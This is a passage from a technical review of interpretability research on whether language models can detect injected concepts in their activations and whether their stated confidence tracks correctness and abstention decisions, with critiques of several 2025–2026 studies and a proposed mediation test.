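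Singh and colleagues repeated this with sentences about everyday conduct, some of it unethical. When the direction came from a probe for unethical conduct, the models predicted the labels well, but they could have done this by recognizing bad conduct in the sentence. The researchers then trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, which gives a direction with no particular meaning, and accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

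Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the labels for directions that capture the main variation in the activations. Its inputs were the averaged input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer processes them. With the same number of examples, it predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

They found something similar for labels that describe how strongly a model's activations represent two competing facts, such as "Paris" and "Rome" when the prompt wrongly places the French capital in Italy. Llama 3 70B had predicted the correct one of three labels 46% of the time for the true fact and 54% for the false one. A classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50% and 55%. This comparison is less even, because the classifier learned from 450 examples and the model from 30.

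These results show that a model can predict well in such tasks without access to its activations, though it may still have some access. The shuffled-label result is also limited, since a model might be able to report on directions it uses even if it can't report on an arbitrary one.

### Odd prompts and injected thoughts

Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so "someone changed my activations" was true exactly when "something is unusual" was true. To separate the two claims, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but began the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept.

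When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injection on none of the control trials, 10.9% of the trials with a real injection and 48.5% of the gaslight trials. Singh and colleagues conclude that four open models frequently mistake gaslight prompts for injections. A fifth, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported an injection.

The two-answer version is ambiguous, however. A user who writes that the model can't stop thinking about sushi, and then asks whether they have put a thought into its mind, might reasonably expect a "yes". The researchers therefore also offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. No model reliably separated the two kinds of manipulation. For Llama 3.1 70B, one wording of the prompt gave these results:

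| What the experimenters did | "No intervention" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Pushed the concept in the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model gave the two explanations about equally often when a concept had been injected, so its answers did not identify where the concept came from. But it reported some kind of interference on 78% of the injected trials and 45% of the gaslight trials, so with this wording it reacted more to injections than to odd prompts. With the other wording, it favoured "injection" regardless of what had happened.

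The open models also may not be doing what Claude does. Singh and colleagues searched for the layer where each model detected injections best, which for Llama 3.1 70B was layer 2 of 80. An edit that early is close to a change in the input, which could explain why the model confuses the two. Claude did best with injections about two thirds of the way through its layers. Researchers outside Anthropic can't run the gaslight test on Claude's activations.

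Singh and colleagues argue that failing to name the source of a state doesn't rule out introspection, because a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where they came from. Passing wouldn't prove introspection either, because a model could learn a telltale sign of each manipulation. They suggest testing whether a supposed detector responds to different kinds of abnormal processing, whether the model uses the detector's signal for other purposes such as hedging, and whether the detector still works when the usual cue is missing. For the rule based on length, the tests would include injections that leave the activation's length unchanged and unusually long activations without an injection.

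### Detection without identification

According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* that models detect that something has happened but can't reliably identify the planted concept, and often give common words instead.

Some of Lindsey's results support this. When he injected random vectors, which have no known meaning, Opus 4.1 claimed to notice something on 9 of 100 trials, though only at a high strength. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones. In both cases, the words the model said it noticed, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern.

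But Lindsey's 20% counts only replies with the right concept, and guessing common words would rarely produce "constellations" or "amphitheaters". Opus 4.1 evidently had information about the content on those trials. That doesn't mean it observed the content, because once the model has said "yes" it has to name something, and the vector raises the score of the matching word. The "yes" is thus the better evidence of a judgement, and the name mainly shows that the vector reached the output. To correct for favourite guesses, an experimenter can compute

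identification = P(names c | c injected) − P(names c | another concept injected).

### Gate heads and router heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, removed the naming step. Their prompt listed ten labelled words, and they injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to answer with that word's label or "none". They scored only the first token, so the model couldn't infer the injection from text it had already written, and no other model had to judge the reply.

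They then patched attention head outputs at the last position of the prompt to find the heads that control the answer. In each model, they selected 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that together affect whether the model reports any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it reports. The last two columns of the table show the effect of resetting the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection.

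| Model | Right position after an injection | False alarms without one | "None" after an injection | "None" after an injection, gate heads reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 10.6% | 37.7% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 37.2% | 25.3% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 12.2% | 23.8% | 80.7% |

The models' answers clearly depend on where the injection is, since guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. But Llama's false alarms are a serious weakness. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, it named a position on 87% of the prompts without an injection.

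In the most informative experiment, the team started from a run without an injection. They replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word on 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word on only 3 to 5%. When only the router heads had outputs from an injected run, "none" remained the most common answer.

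This is evidence against the simplest account, in which the injection directly pushes the model towards a position label. Information about the position isn't enough for the model to report it, because other heads affect whether it does. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which early features that respond to an injection suppress later ones that produce the default "no".

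The gate heads may be the variable for "I notice something", which Lindsey's experiment did not identify. But Zou and colleagues selected these heads because they affect whether the model answers with a position or "none", so they might control a general preference for "none". Patching the same heads during an unrelated task with the same possible answers, such as finding a misspelled word in a list, would test this.

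Zou and colleagues also argue against a generic anomaly detector. When they injected random directions of the same length, the models reported positions no more often than without an injection. A rule that reacts only to the size of the change would have responded. The gate heads give the same impression. An attention head compares a query with a key at each position, and its response to the main component of a change in the keys is

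response = σ × (v·q),

where σ is the size of that component, v its direction and q the query. For concepts that the models located well, σ was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for concepts they located badly, but v·q was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. How well the change lined up with what the head reads mattered more than its size.

The comparison with random directions isn't fair, because Zou and colleagues searched the vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that the models located best, but didn't screen the random directions. This selection could explain part of the difference. They also injected at the output of the first layer in Llama and Gemma and of the fourth in Qwen, with vectors three to six times as long as the original activation. A concept vector taken after a single layer may not represent much of the concept. Putting the concept's word into the list without an injection did not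 produce the effect, so the models weren't just picking out a word that didn't belong.

Finally, the models never had to say which concept was planted. Detection can depend on the vector's direction, as Zou and colleagues find, even if the model cannot identify the concept.

### No detection in eight open models

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and found no usable detection of changes to their activations. Ferrara zeroed, rescaled, added noise to or replaced activations, then compared the models' reports with those from sham trials, which used the same questions without an intervention. For Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.5007 across 11,216 pairs of trials.

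Two checks show that the test could have found an effect, because the information is available inside the model and training can teach the model to report it. A linear probe on the altered layer distinguished intervention trials from sham trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and probes on later layers made no errors on the 48 test examples. Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report one kind of intervention. On directions it had not seen in training, the model was right on all 100 intervention trials and all 100 sham trials.

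This doesn't contradict Lindsey's result, because Ferrara planted no concepts and tested much smaller models. One of them, GLM-4-9B, reported a change on about 5% of sham trials and 7% of intervention trials, but on 38% of trials with a random direction added as a control. Ferrara reads such differences as a response to disturbance in general, but they still show that one model's reports can be affected by some edits and not by others.

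### Why an AUROC of 0.647 isn't self-knowledge

One result in Ferrara's study looks like an exception. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" on all 94 intervention trials and all 96 sham trials in which its answer was readable, but the confidence it gave these answers predicted whether they were right, with an AUROC of 0.647. This does not necessarily mean that the model can detect that an answer might be wrong while still giving it.

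The model always gives the same answer, which is right on every sham trial and wrong on every intervention trial. Predicting whether the answer is right is therefore the same as distinguishing sham trials from intervention trials. The model's confidence averaged 0.858 on sham trials and 0.620 on intervention trials. The AUROC shows only that the intervention tends to lower the model's stated confidence.

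If the model had answered "something changed" every time, and its confidence on each trial had stayed the same, it would have been right only on the intervention trials, where its confidence was lower. The AUROC would have been 1 − 0.647 = 0.353, which is worse than chance. The confidence scores can't be an assessment of the answer, because their apparent quality depends on which fixed answer they accompany.

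The drop in confidence carries some information about the intervention, so it meets the minimal tracking claim for that outcome. But altering the activations might lower any number the model gives. An experimenter could test this by asking, on the same trials, how confident the model is that Paris is in France. If that confidence falls as much, the effect does not depend on the question about changes. The result is also the highest of eight models' scores, with no correction for picking the highest, although its 95% interval (0.577 to 0.719) is well above 0.5.

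### Numeric ratings of emotion-like states

In some of Lindsey's trials, Opus 4.1 described emotional reactions to the injection. An experimenter can check whether there was an injection and what it contained, but not whether the reaction occurred. The same problem affects studies that ask a model to rate a state such as calmness from 0 to 10.

If experimenters plant a number in a model, they can check whether the model reports it correctly. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options, such as flats or refrigerators, for 100 imaginary people, each with random weights for the options' features. The training data contained the choices but not the weights. When asked how heavily they weighted each feature, the models gave numbers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights implied by their choices. Before fine-tuning,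 the models' reports were unrelated to those weights. The fine-tuned models may have stored facts about their preferences during training instead of monitoring each decision.

Nothing comparable exists for calmness. An experimenter can inject a "calm" vector at several strengths α and fit

rating = a + bα.

The slope b measures how much the rating changes with the strength of the vector. Suppose one model gives ratings of 4, 5 and 6 at three strengths, the first of them zero, and another gives 7, 8 and 9. The slopes are equal, and no fact determines whether 4 or 7 is the right rating without an injection. The experimenter can compute an AUROC for how well the ratings identify which of two runs had the stronger injection, but can't compute an ECE, because there is no correct calmness rating for a given vector strength.

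Even a steep slope may only reflect a push towards high numbers or calm words. Asking the model how agitated it is would reveal this, and asking it to rate a character in a story would show whether the effect is specific to its reports about itself.

Without injecting a state, an experimenter might compare the model's ratings of its own calmness with the output of a probe for calmness. Agreement would show that the two vary together, but both might follow the tone of the conversation. If a classifier that sees only the text predicts the ratings as well as the probe does, the ratings are no evidence of a state beyond what the conversation already shows.

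## Running both tests on one model

An experimenter with access to a model's activations can run the representation test and the tracking test on the same questions. Running both can help determine whether the variable that controls the report is also the one that makes the report informative, which neither test can establish alone.

### The combined design

The experiment has four steps.

1. The model answers a large set of questions, reports its confidence in each answer and, in a separate run, acts on the answer, for example by giving it to a user or withholding it. The experimenter grades the answers before looking at the reports.
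2. On one part of the data, the experimenter finds a direction v_R that moves the report under steering, and a direction v_Y that predicts whether the answer is right.
3. The experimenter measures the overlap of the two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 0 if they are at right angles.
4. On the remaining questions, the experimenter steers along v_R, along v_Y and along random directions of the same length, and each time records the reports, the task answers and the later actions.

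The record should include the model's task answers, because an edit made before the model answers can change the answer and therefore the outcome. It should also include the model's actions, since an edit may change the model's statements about an answer without changing how the model uses that answer.

To see how to read the scores after an edit, suppose the experimenters do find a direction that controls the reports of Model B from the 100-question example.

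| Edit to model B's reports | "Sure": right / wrong | "Unsure": right / wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 / 5 | 15 / 35 | 0.81 |
| Reverse every report | 15 / 35 | 45 / 5 | 0.19 |
| Make every report "sure" | 60 / 40 | 0 / 0 | 0.50 |

Reversing every report changes the AUROC from 0.81 to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The model still gets the same 60 questions right in every row. The drop shows that the edit affected the reports, but not that the direction carried information about correctness before the edit. Any edit that forces the same report every time gives an AUROC of 0.50.

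### Confidence predicts what the model will do

Kumaran ran most of this design, using a task adapted from experiments in which a rodent picks a side and then decides whether to wait for its reward. The model answers a question and, in a separate run, rates its confidence. Later it sees the question and its answer again, and either gives the answer to a fictitious user or abstains. Nothing in the first stage mentions this choice.

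Each confidence rating therefore has two AUROCs on the same trials, one for correctness and one for the choice to commit or abstain. Their difference is the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness).

Four models answered two question sets without written reasoning. The gap for labelled confidence was between 0.05 and 0.26. The gap for calibrated token probabilities was between −0.06 and 0.14, with a median near zero. The gap for verbal confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of four reasoning models and four question sets, with a median of 0.16.

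A gap can arise even if confidence contains only information about correctness. If model B abstains whenever it reports "unsure", its reports predict abstention with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.81, a gap of 0.19. Kumaran therefore used linear regression to remove the part of verbal confidence that could be predicted from token probabilities. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

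In some combinations the remainder was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, with an AUROC as low as 0.40. Kumaran takes this as evidence against the idea that verbal confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness. But subtraction can produce such a reversal by itself. Suppose that verbal confidence reflects only an answer's fluency F, and that token probability reflects F and real knowledge K in equal and independent amounts. The regression then subtracts half of the token signal:

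F − ½(F + K) = ½F − ½K.

The remainder falls as knowledge rises, even though verbal confidence never depended on knowledge. The reversal is still hard to reconcile with a pure estimate of correctness, but it doesn't mean that verbal confidence contains an inverted estimate.

The gap also has a simpler explanation than a special state of readiness to commit. The model gives both the rating and the choice after rereading the same answer, so any quirk in how it reads that answer, such as a preference for familiar names, affects both replies but not whether the answer is correct.

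The activations show a similar pattern. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations for 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The activations came from just after the answer, before the model received the request to commit or abstain. This position is the counterpart of the newline that influences confidence in Gemma 3.

| What the probe predicts | Peak AUROC at the end of the question | Peak AUROC just after the answer |
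|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Whether the model will abstain | 0.68 | 0.94 |

As expected, the second probe did better. The choice is the model's own output, produced without random sampling from much the same text, so the activations could in principle determine it almost completely. Whether the answer is right, by contrast, may depend on facts the model never learned. The rise from 0.68 to 0.94 is more interesting, because it means most of what predicts the choice appears only once the model has an answer to judge.

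At layer 38, where the model's choice was easiest to predict, the two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.01. Kumaran also reports that activations along the abstention direction fell into two clusters. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the trials, close to the abstention rate of 15.3%. This result would be striking on held-out trials but much weaker if the probe was fitted to the same trials, because a probe with thousands of weights can separate 2,000 trials into whatever two groups it is trained on.

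### Steering the decision to abstain

For the intervention, Kumaran built two steering vectors instead of using either of those probe directions. One was the difference between trials with high and low verbal confidence, and the other was the difference between trials with high and low token probability. In Gemma 4 these vectors overlapped, with cosines from 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers. Kumaran removed the overlap from each vector, scaled what remained to 12% of the activation's length, and added it to the activation at the last token of the prompt that asks for the decision.

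Steering towards low verbal confidence made the model abstain more often on 200 test questions. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained without steering. The part of the verbal-confidence direction that is not shared with token probability can therefore influence whether the model abstains.

The token-probability direction, with the shared part removed, also changed the abstention rate, so the effect isn't unique to verbal confidence. The model had to reply "A" to commit or "B" to abstain at the position Kumaran steered, so steering that only made the letter "B" more likely would look the same as steering that lowered confidence. Swapping the letters would test whether this happened.

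The main gap in the combined design is that a change in the abstention rate doesn't show which additional answers the model withheld. If the model withholds ten more answers and eight are wrong, steering has helped it hold back wrong answers. If the ten are a random sample, steering has only made the model more cautious. Steering along the verbal-confidence vector also doesn't show how the model's reported confidence would change if the experimenter intervened on the direction that predicts correctness.

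### What a right angle between two directions means

Two properties can be related in a model even when the cosine between their probe directions is near zero, so a near-zero cosine doesn't show that the model computes its report and its estimate of correctness separately. In Kumaran's behavioural results, the non-reasoning models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in every combination of model and question set, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The two properties were also related in Gemma 4, although their probe directions were at right angles.

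A tiny example shows how this can happen. Let an activation have two numbers that are always equal, h = (c, c), where c is the model's certainty. One probe reads the first number along u = (1, 0), and the other reads the second along v = (0, 1). The directions have a cosine of 0, but the readings are identical. In general, the covariance of two readings is

Cov(u·h, v·h) = uᵀΣv,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It can be large when uᵀv = 0. The angle describes where two pieces of information sit in the residual stream, and the covariance describes whether they vary together.

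Two pieces of information can also have the same origin. For example, a variable at layer 10 may feed two components that write to perpendicular directions by layer 20. An experimenter who looks only at layer 20 will find the two directions and miss their common cause.

A linear probe can even miss confidence when a single variable at one layer encodes both the answer and the confidence. Suppose a model decides which of two patches has the higher contrast, and the variable e measures its evidence, positive for the right patch and negative for the left. The sign of e determines the answer and its size determines the confidence. Very confident trials lie at both ends of the e axis, so their average e is the same as that of unsure trials, and a linear probe can't read confidence from e.

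The estimates are noisy too. If two probes estimate the same true direction but each has a cosine of only 0.3 with it, their cosine with each other will be about 0.09. A simple control is to fit the correctness probe twice, on separate halves of the questions. If the two versions have a cosine of 0.09 with each other, a cosine of −0.01 between the correctness probe and the report direction is almost uninformative. A high cosine isn't conclusive either, since later layers may use only the part that the two directions don't share.

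The result also depends on how the experimenter constructs the directions. In Gemma 3, Kumaran found roughly perpendicular probes for correctness and abstention, as in Gemma 4, which suggests separation. But the vectors for verbal confidence and token probability had a cosine of about 0.80. Since token probability was the better guide to correctness in these models, this comparison suggests a great deal of overlap.

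Gemma 3's confidence reports on TriviaQA have an AUROC of 0.71, which fits neither extreme. The reports contain some information about correctness, but some is missing or lost before it reaches them, and an angle can't measure how much.

### Steering stated confidence to match a probe

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models have good information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and had each model attempt every question 50 times to measure its accuracy on that question. A linear probe then predicted this accuracy from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured accuracy.

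To measure stated confidence, they asked the model to rate how sure it was that it could solve a problem. They told it not to attempt a solution, so the rating would be based only on the question. A probe predicted these ratings well (R² up to 0.85 on held-out questions).

The cosine between the two directions depended on the method and the prompt.

| How Miao and Ungar found the directions in Qwen2.5-7B | Cosine |
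|---|---|
| Weights of two regression probes | below 0.04 at every layer |
| Differences between group averages, rating only | up to 0.26 |
| Differences between group averages, rating and solving in one reply | as low as −0.63 |

They attribute the last row to "reasoning contamination", in which working on the problem disrupts the assessment of confidence. The published prompt makes this doubtful. The model was told to give its rating before its working, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal shows that the angle changes with the instructions, but not why.

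They also compared larger sets of directions. After they removed ten directions that predict accuracy, a new probe still recovered 96–99% of the original R² for stated confidence. When they removed directions that predict stated confidence instead, the accuracy probe kept 72–96% of its R². This is better evidence that the two are separate than a single angle, though the 72% result suggests they may overlap somewhat.

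To build the steering vector, Miao and Ungar added notes to the prompt, such as an instruction to assign a confidence below 20 to most problems. For each question, they subtracted the average activation on low-confidence runs from the average on high-confidence runs. Comparing runs on the same question removes differences in difficulty. Contrary to their claim, it doesn't remove the effect of the notes, because the notes differ between the runs, so the vector may partly represent obedience to an instruction about ratings.

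Steering did control the ratings. On TriviaQA, Llama's average stated confidence was 48.1% without steering, 17.8% at the strongest negative setting and 87.7% at the strongest positive one. A vector built only from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on general-knowledge questions, though the effect was much weaker in Qwen.

Miao and Ungar then joined the two directions in a procedure that corrects each rating:

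1. The accuracy probe estimates the chance that the model will solve a question.
2. A separate set of questions supplies a curve of average stated confidence against steering strength.
3. The procedure reads off the strength that should produce the probe's estimate and steers the model by that amount.

| Model | ECE before, in percentage points | ECE after | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
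| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 |

Miao and Ungar summarize this as a 4- to 7-fold improvement, but the values in their table give factors from 3.4 to 10.6. Either way, the reports became much better calibrated on these mathematics problems.

The improvement doesn't show that the model now uses its own estimate of accuracy. A probe reads the estimate, a curve outside the model converts it into a steering strength, and the model then states roughly the number the experimenters chose. One natural baseline would be to print the probe's estimate directly, which could work as well as steering. Another would be to recalibrate the unsteered ratings on the same separate questions, which can lower ECE without access to activations.

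The experiment also shows the value of recording task answers. When the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in one reply, stronger steering of the rating made it solve fewer problems. Miao and Ungar avoided this by collecting ratings and solutions in separate runs. In a single run, a change in how well the ratings matched the solutions could have come from a change in either one.

### One edit, scored on words and actions

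A direction for confidence might also change what a model says about itself without changing how it acts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this for willingness to take risks in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They applied the same steering vector while the model filled in a questionnaire and while it played a game in which each extra card or balloon pump raises both the reward and the risk. They counted an effect if it was much larger than the effects of random directions.

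| Source of the steering vector | Changed behaviour | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

The instructions seem to have revealed a disposition that affects both. But once Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions for surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. The vectors built from the model's choices kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other game, so they may represent a way of playing one game more than an attitude to risk.

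When the researchers combined a direction for behaviour with one for self-report, they could shift the model's behaviour and self-report together. When they reversed the sign of one direction, reported and actual risk-taking moved opposite ways in 69–89% of the combinations, depending on the model. So someone who can control what a model reports about its behaviour can't necessarily control the behaviour itself.

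Kocielnik and colleagues also address the problem with angles by testing separately whether two steering vectors overlap and whether one depends on the other during the computation. To test overlap, they subtract one direction from the other vector and inject what remains. To test dependence, they inject the full vector but remove the other direction from the activations at every layer and token. If a report vector loses its effect only in the second test, later layers must be converting it into the other direction, even though the two were perpendicular at the start. The same two tests would suit v_R and v_Y.

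### Putting confidence or doubt into the text

Experimenters without access to activations can write a confidence report into the model's reasoning and see how its actions change. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested reasoning models that could either answer a question or call a tool for help. They stopped the model at the end of its reasoning and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model then made its choice. The two runs were identical up to the inserted sentence.

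They define sensitivity S as the difference in how often the model calls the tool:

S = P(tool | doubt) − P(tool | confidence).

Targeting concerns the decisions that changed from the original run. A change is well targeted if the model ends up calling the tool on a question it gets wrong without help, or answering one it gets right. With WT as the share of changes that are well targeted, the lift is

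L = WT − WT_random,

where WT_random is the share expected if the same number of changes fell on questions at random.

A hypothetical model would get 60 of 100 questions right without help, and at first it answers all of them itself. A sentence of doubt makes it call the tool on 20. If those 20 were chosen at random, an average of 8 would be questions the model would get wrong alone, so WT_random is 40%. If 15 of the 20 are questions it would get wrong, WT is 75% and the lift is 35 percentage points. If doubt instead makes it call the tool on all 100, WT is 40% and the lift is zero.

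Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the median sensitivity was 20.6 percentage points, the median WT was 42%, and the median lift was only 2 points. These figures varied widely between models.

| Model and question set | S | WT | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 14.0 | 58.2% | 18.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, MuSiQue | 66.5 | 29.1% | −0.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, MuSiQue | 24.2 | 36.9% | −7.9 |
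| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, StrategyQA | 70.0 | 47.7% | −1.1 |

Most of these models act on expressions of confidence without checking them against their own ability. This is less damning than it sounds, because the inserted sentence is the same for easy and hard questions. It therefore contains no information about correctness, and the lift can be positive only if the model disregards the sentence on the right questions. Without any inserted sentence, the models already called the tool somewhat more often on questions they got wrong (a median difference of 5.6 points). Saxena and Upadhyay also judged ability from one attempt per question, so lucky and unlucky attempts add errors to the labels, which tends to pull the measured lift towards zero.

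Sensitivity may also include effects of wording. For Qwen3-32B on StrategyQA, inserting the neutral sentence "This is the answer I arrived at." reduced tool use by 31.4 points compared with inserting nothing.

These results connect a report to an action but leave out the combined design's internal variable. A follow-up could insert sentences that match a correctness probe's output on each question. If the model then made better decisions about when to call the tool, accurate reports would be useful to it, even if it doesn't produce them unprompted.

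### A readable error signal without a causal test

A probe may also detect one fact very well and still be useless for predicting another. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. In all five model variants, a linear probe distinguished the corrupted versions from clean ones with an AUROC of about 0.98 or higher. It also detected kinds of error absent from its training data, with AUROCs above 0.91.

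The models' text showed almost no sign of this. The four that answered without extended reasoning never hedged. When required to give a confidence score, the models used the two ends of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both ends.

The probe's score did not predict which problems the model would get wrong when corrupted after getting the clean version right (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53, near chance). Goel and colleagues call the contrast "knowing but not saying", but the probe detects a wrong number in the context, and a model could recognize every corrupted step without representing whether its final answer will be right.

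Despite the near-chance result, the activations may still contain information about the final answer. The probe was trained to detect corruption but scored on predicting failure, and a probe trained on failure itself might have done better. There were also few failures caused by corruption to predict, because most models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, and corruption lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points.

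When the researchers had the model redo the corrupted step, the share of problems the probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy hardly improved. The researchers edited the text, not the direction the probe reads, so this result can't establish whether the model uses that direction. Goel and colleagues rightly claim only "decodability, not causation", and leave patching and mediation tests for later work.

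### Looking for a cause shared by report and behaviour

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked directly for such a connection. They extended Plunkett's earlier work on whether fine-tuned models can report the weights behind the choices they make for fictional characters. A report is faithful if its weights match those implied by the choices, and checking this is a tracking test. A report is grounded if it and the choices have a common cause inside the model.

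Qwen3-32B learned to report its preferences even though it was trained only on choices. After 1,000 training steps, its choices followed the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

The researchers then taught both versions new characters, one per adapter (a small set of extra weights). This gave 32 matched pairs, each with one faithful and one unfaithful model. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the report, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two patterns. The average was 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.36.

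In the faithful models, the reports and the choices both relied most on layer 38. In the unfaithful ones, the reports also relied most on layer 38, but the choices relied most on layer 49. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that reports become accurate once the preferences are early enough in the network for existing reporting machinery to use them. An experiment on the smaller Qwen3-14B fits this idea. Its reports were much more accurate when the team trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers than when they also trained the later ones.

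They also tested the overlap by intervention. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched off all but the top ones, and ran the other task. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share of the adapter's effect, so the weights that matter for choosing evidently matter for reporting too.

This is stronger evidence than an angle between two probes, but it concerns shared weights, and one weight matrix can take part in several computations. Training length is also a confound. Every faithful model started from the version trained for 3,000 steps and every unfaithful one from the version trained for 1,000, so longer training could have increased both faithfulness and overlap without one depending on the other. The researchers acknowledge that the two groups' scores are too close to classify a single model. Some faithful models had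 low similarity, and their reports may be accurate for reasons unrelated to the process that makes the choices.

### What evidence of mediation would look like

To show that one representation both tracks whether the answer is right and controls the model's report, an experimenter has to show mediation, meaning that correctness affects the report through that representation. The experiment can start by substituting two equally plausible answers to the same question q, a right one a₁ and a wrong one a₀. The total effect of correctness is the difference in average stated confidence R between a₁ and a₀.

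The experimenter then runs the model with the wrong answer in the prompt, but sets Z to the value it had with the right answer:

effect through Z = E[R | q, a₀, Z ← Z(q, a₁)] − E[R | q, a₀].

Suppose the average confidence is 0.80 for right answers and 0.30 for wrong ones, and the patch raises the wrong-answer average to 0.70. The total effect is then 0.50, and Z alone can transmit 80% of it (0.40).

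The opposite patch puts the wrong answer's value of Z into the run with the right answer. If stated confidence falls from 0.80 to about 0.40, most of the difference in confidence between the two runs also depends on Z in this direction. If it stays at 0.80, another route can keep confidence high without Z. As a control, copying Z from a different question with a right answer and the same stated confidence should leave the confidence unchanged. Patching the whole site guards against an effect that runs through a path the model normally leaves inactive.

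The experiment that restored Gemma 3's verdicts through the newline alone came close to this. But the researchers restored a whole activation, which may have held the answer as well as an assessment of it. To attribute the effect to an assessment, they would need a smaller variable that also works when they move it to an unrelated question.

The direction v_Y also needs to be tested. Steering along it should change the report, and the change should disappear when the experimenter holds Z at its original value. If the change persists, v_Y influences the report by a route other than Z. If steering along v_Y doesn't change the report even when Z is free to vary, the probe may be reading information that doesn't affect the report.

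The last test uses the model's own answers, because substituted ones may be easier to judge. The experimenter fixes Z at its average value on every question and recalculates the AUROC. Suppose it drops from 0.71 to 0.55, while the task answers stay the same and fixing random directions causes no comparable drop. That would mean that much of the information in the reports depends on Z. If the model also no longer withholds wrong answers more often than right ones, Z also contributes to its choice of which answers to withhold.

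A small drop would be harder to interpret because Gemma 3 seems to have at least two routes from the answer to the report. Each could transmit 80% of the effect on its own, so the experimenter should hold them fixed together as well as one at a time.
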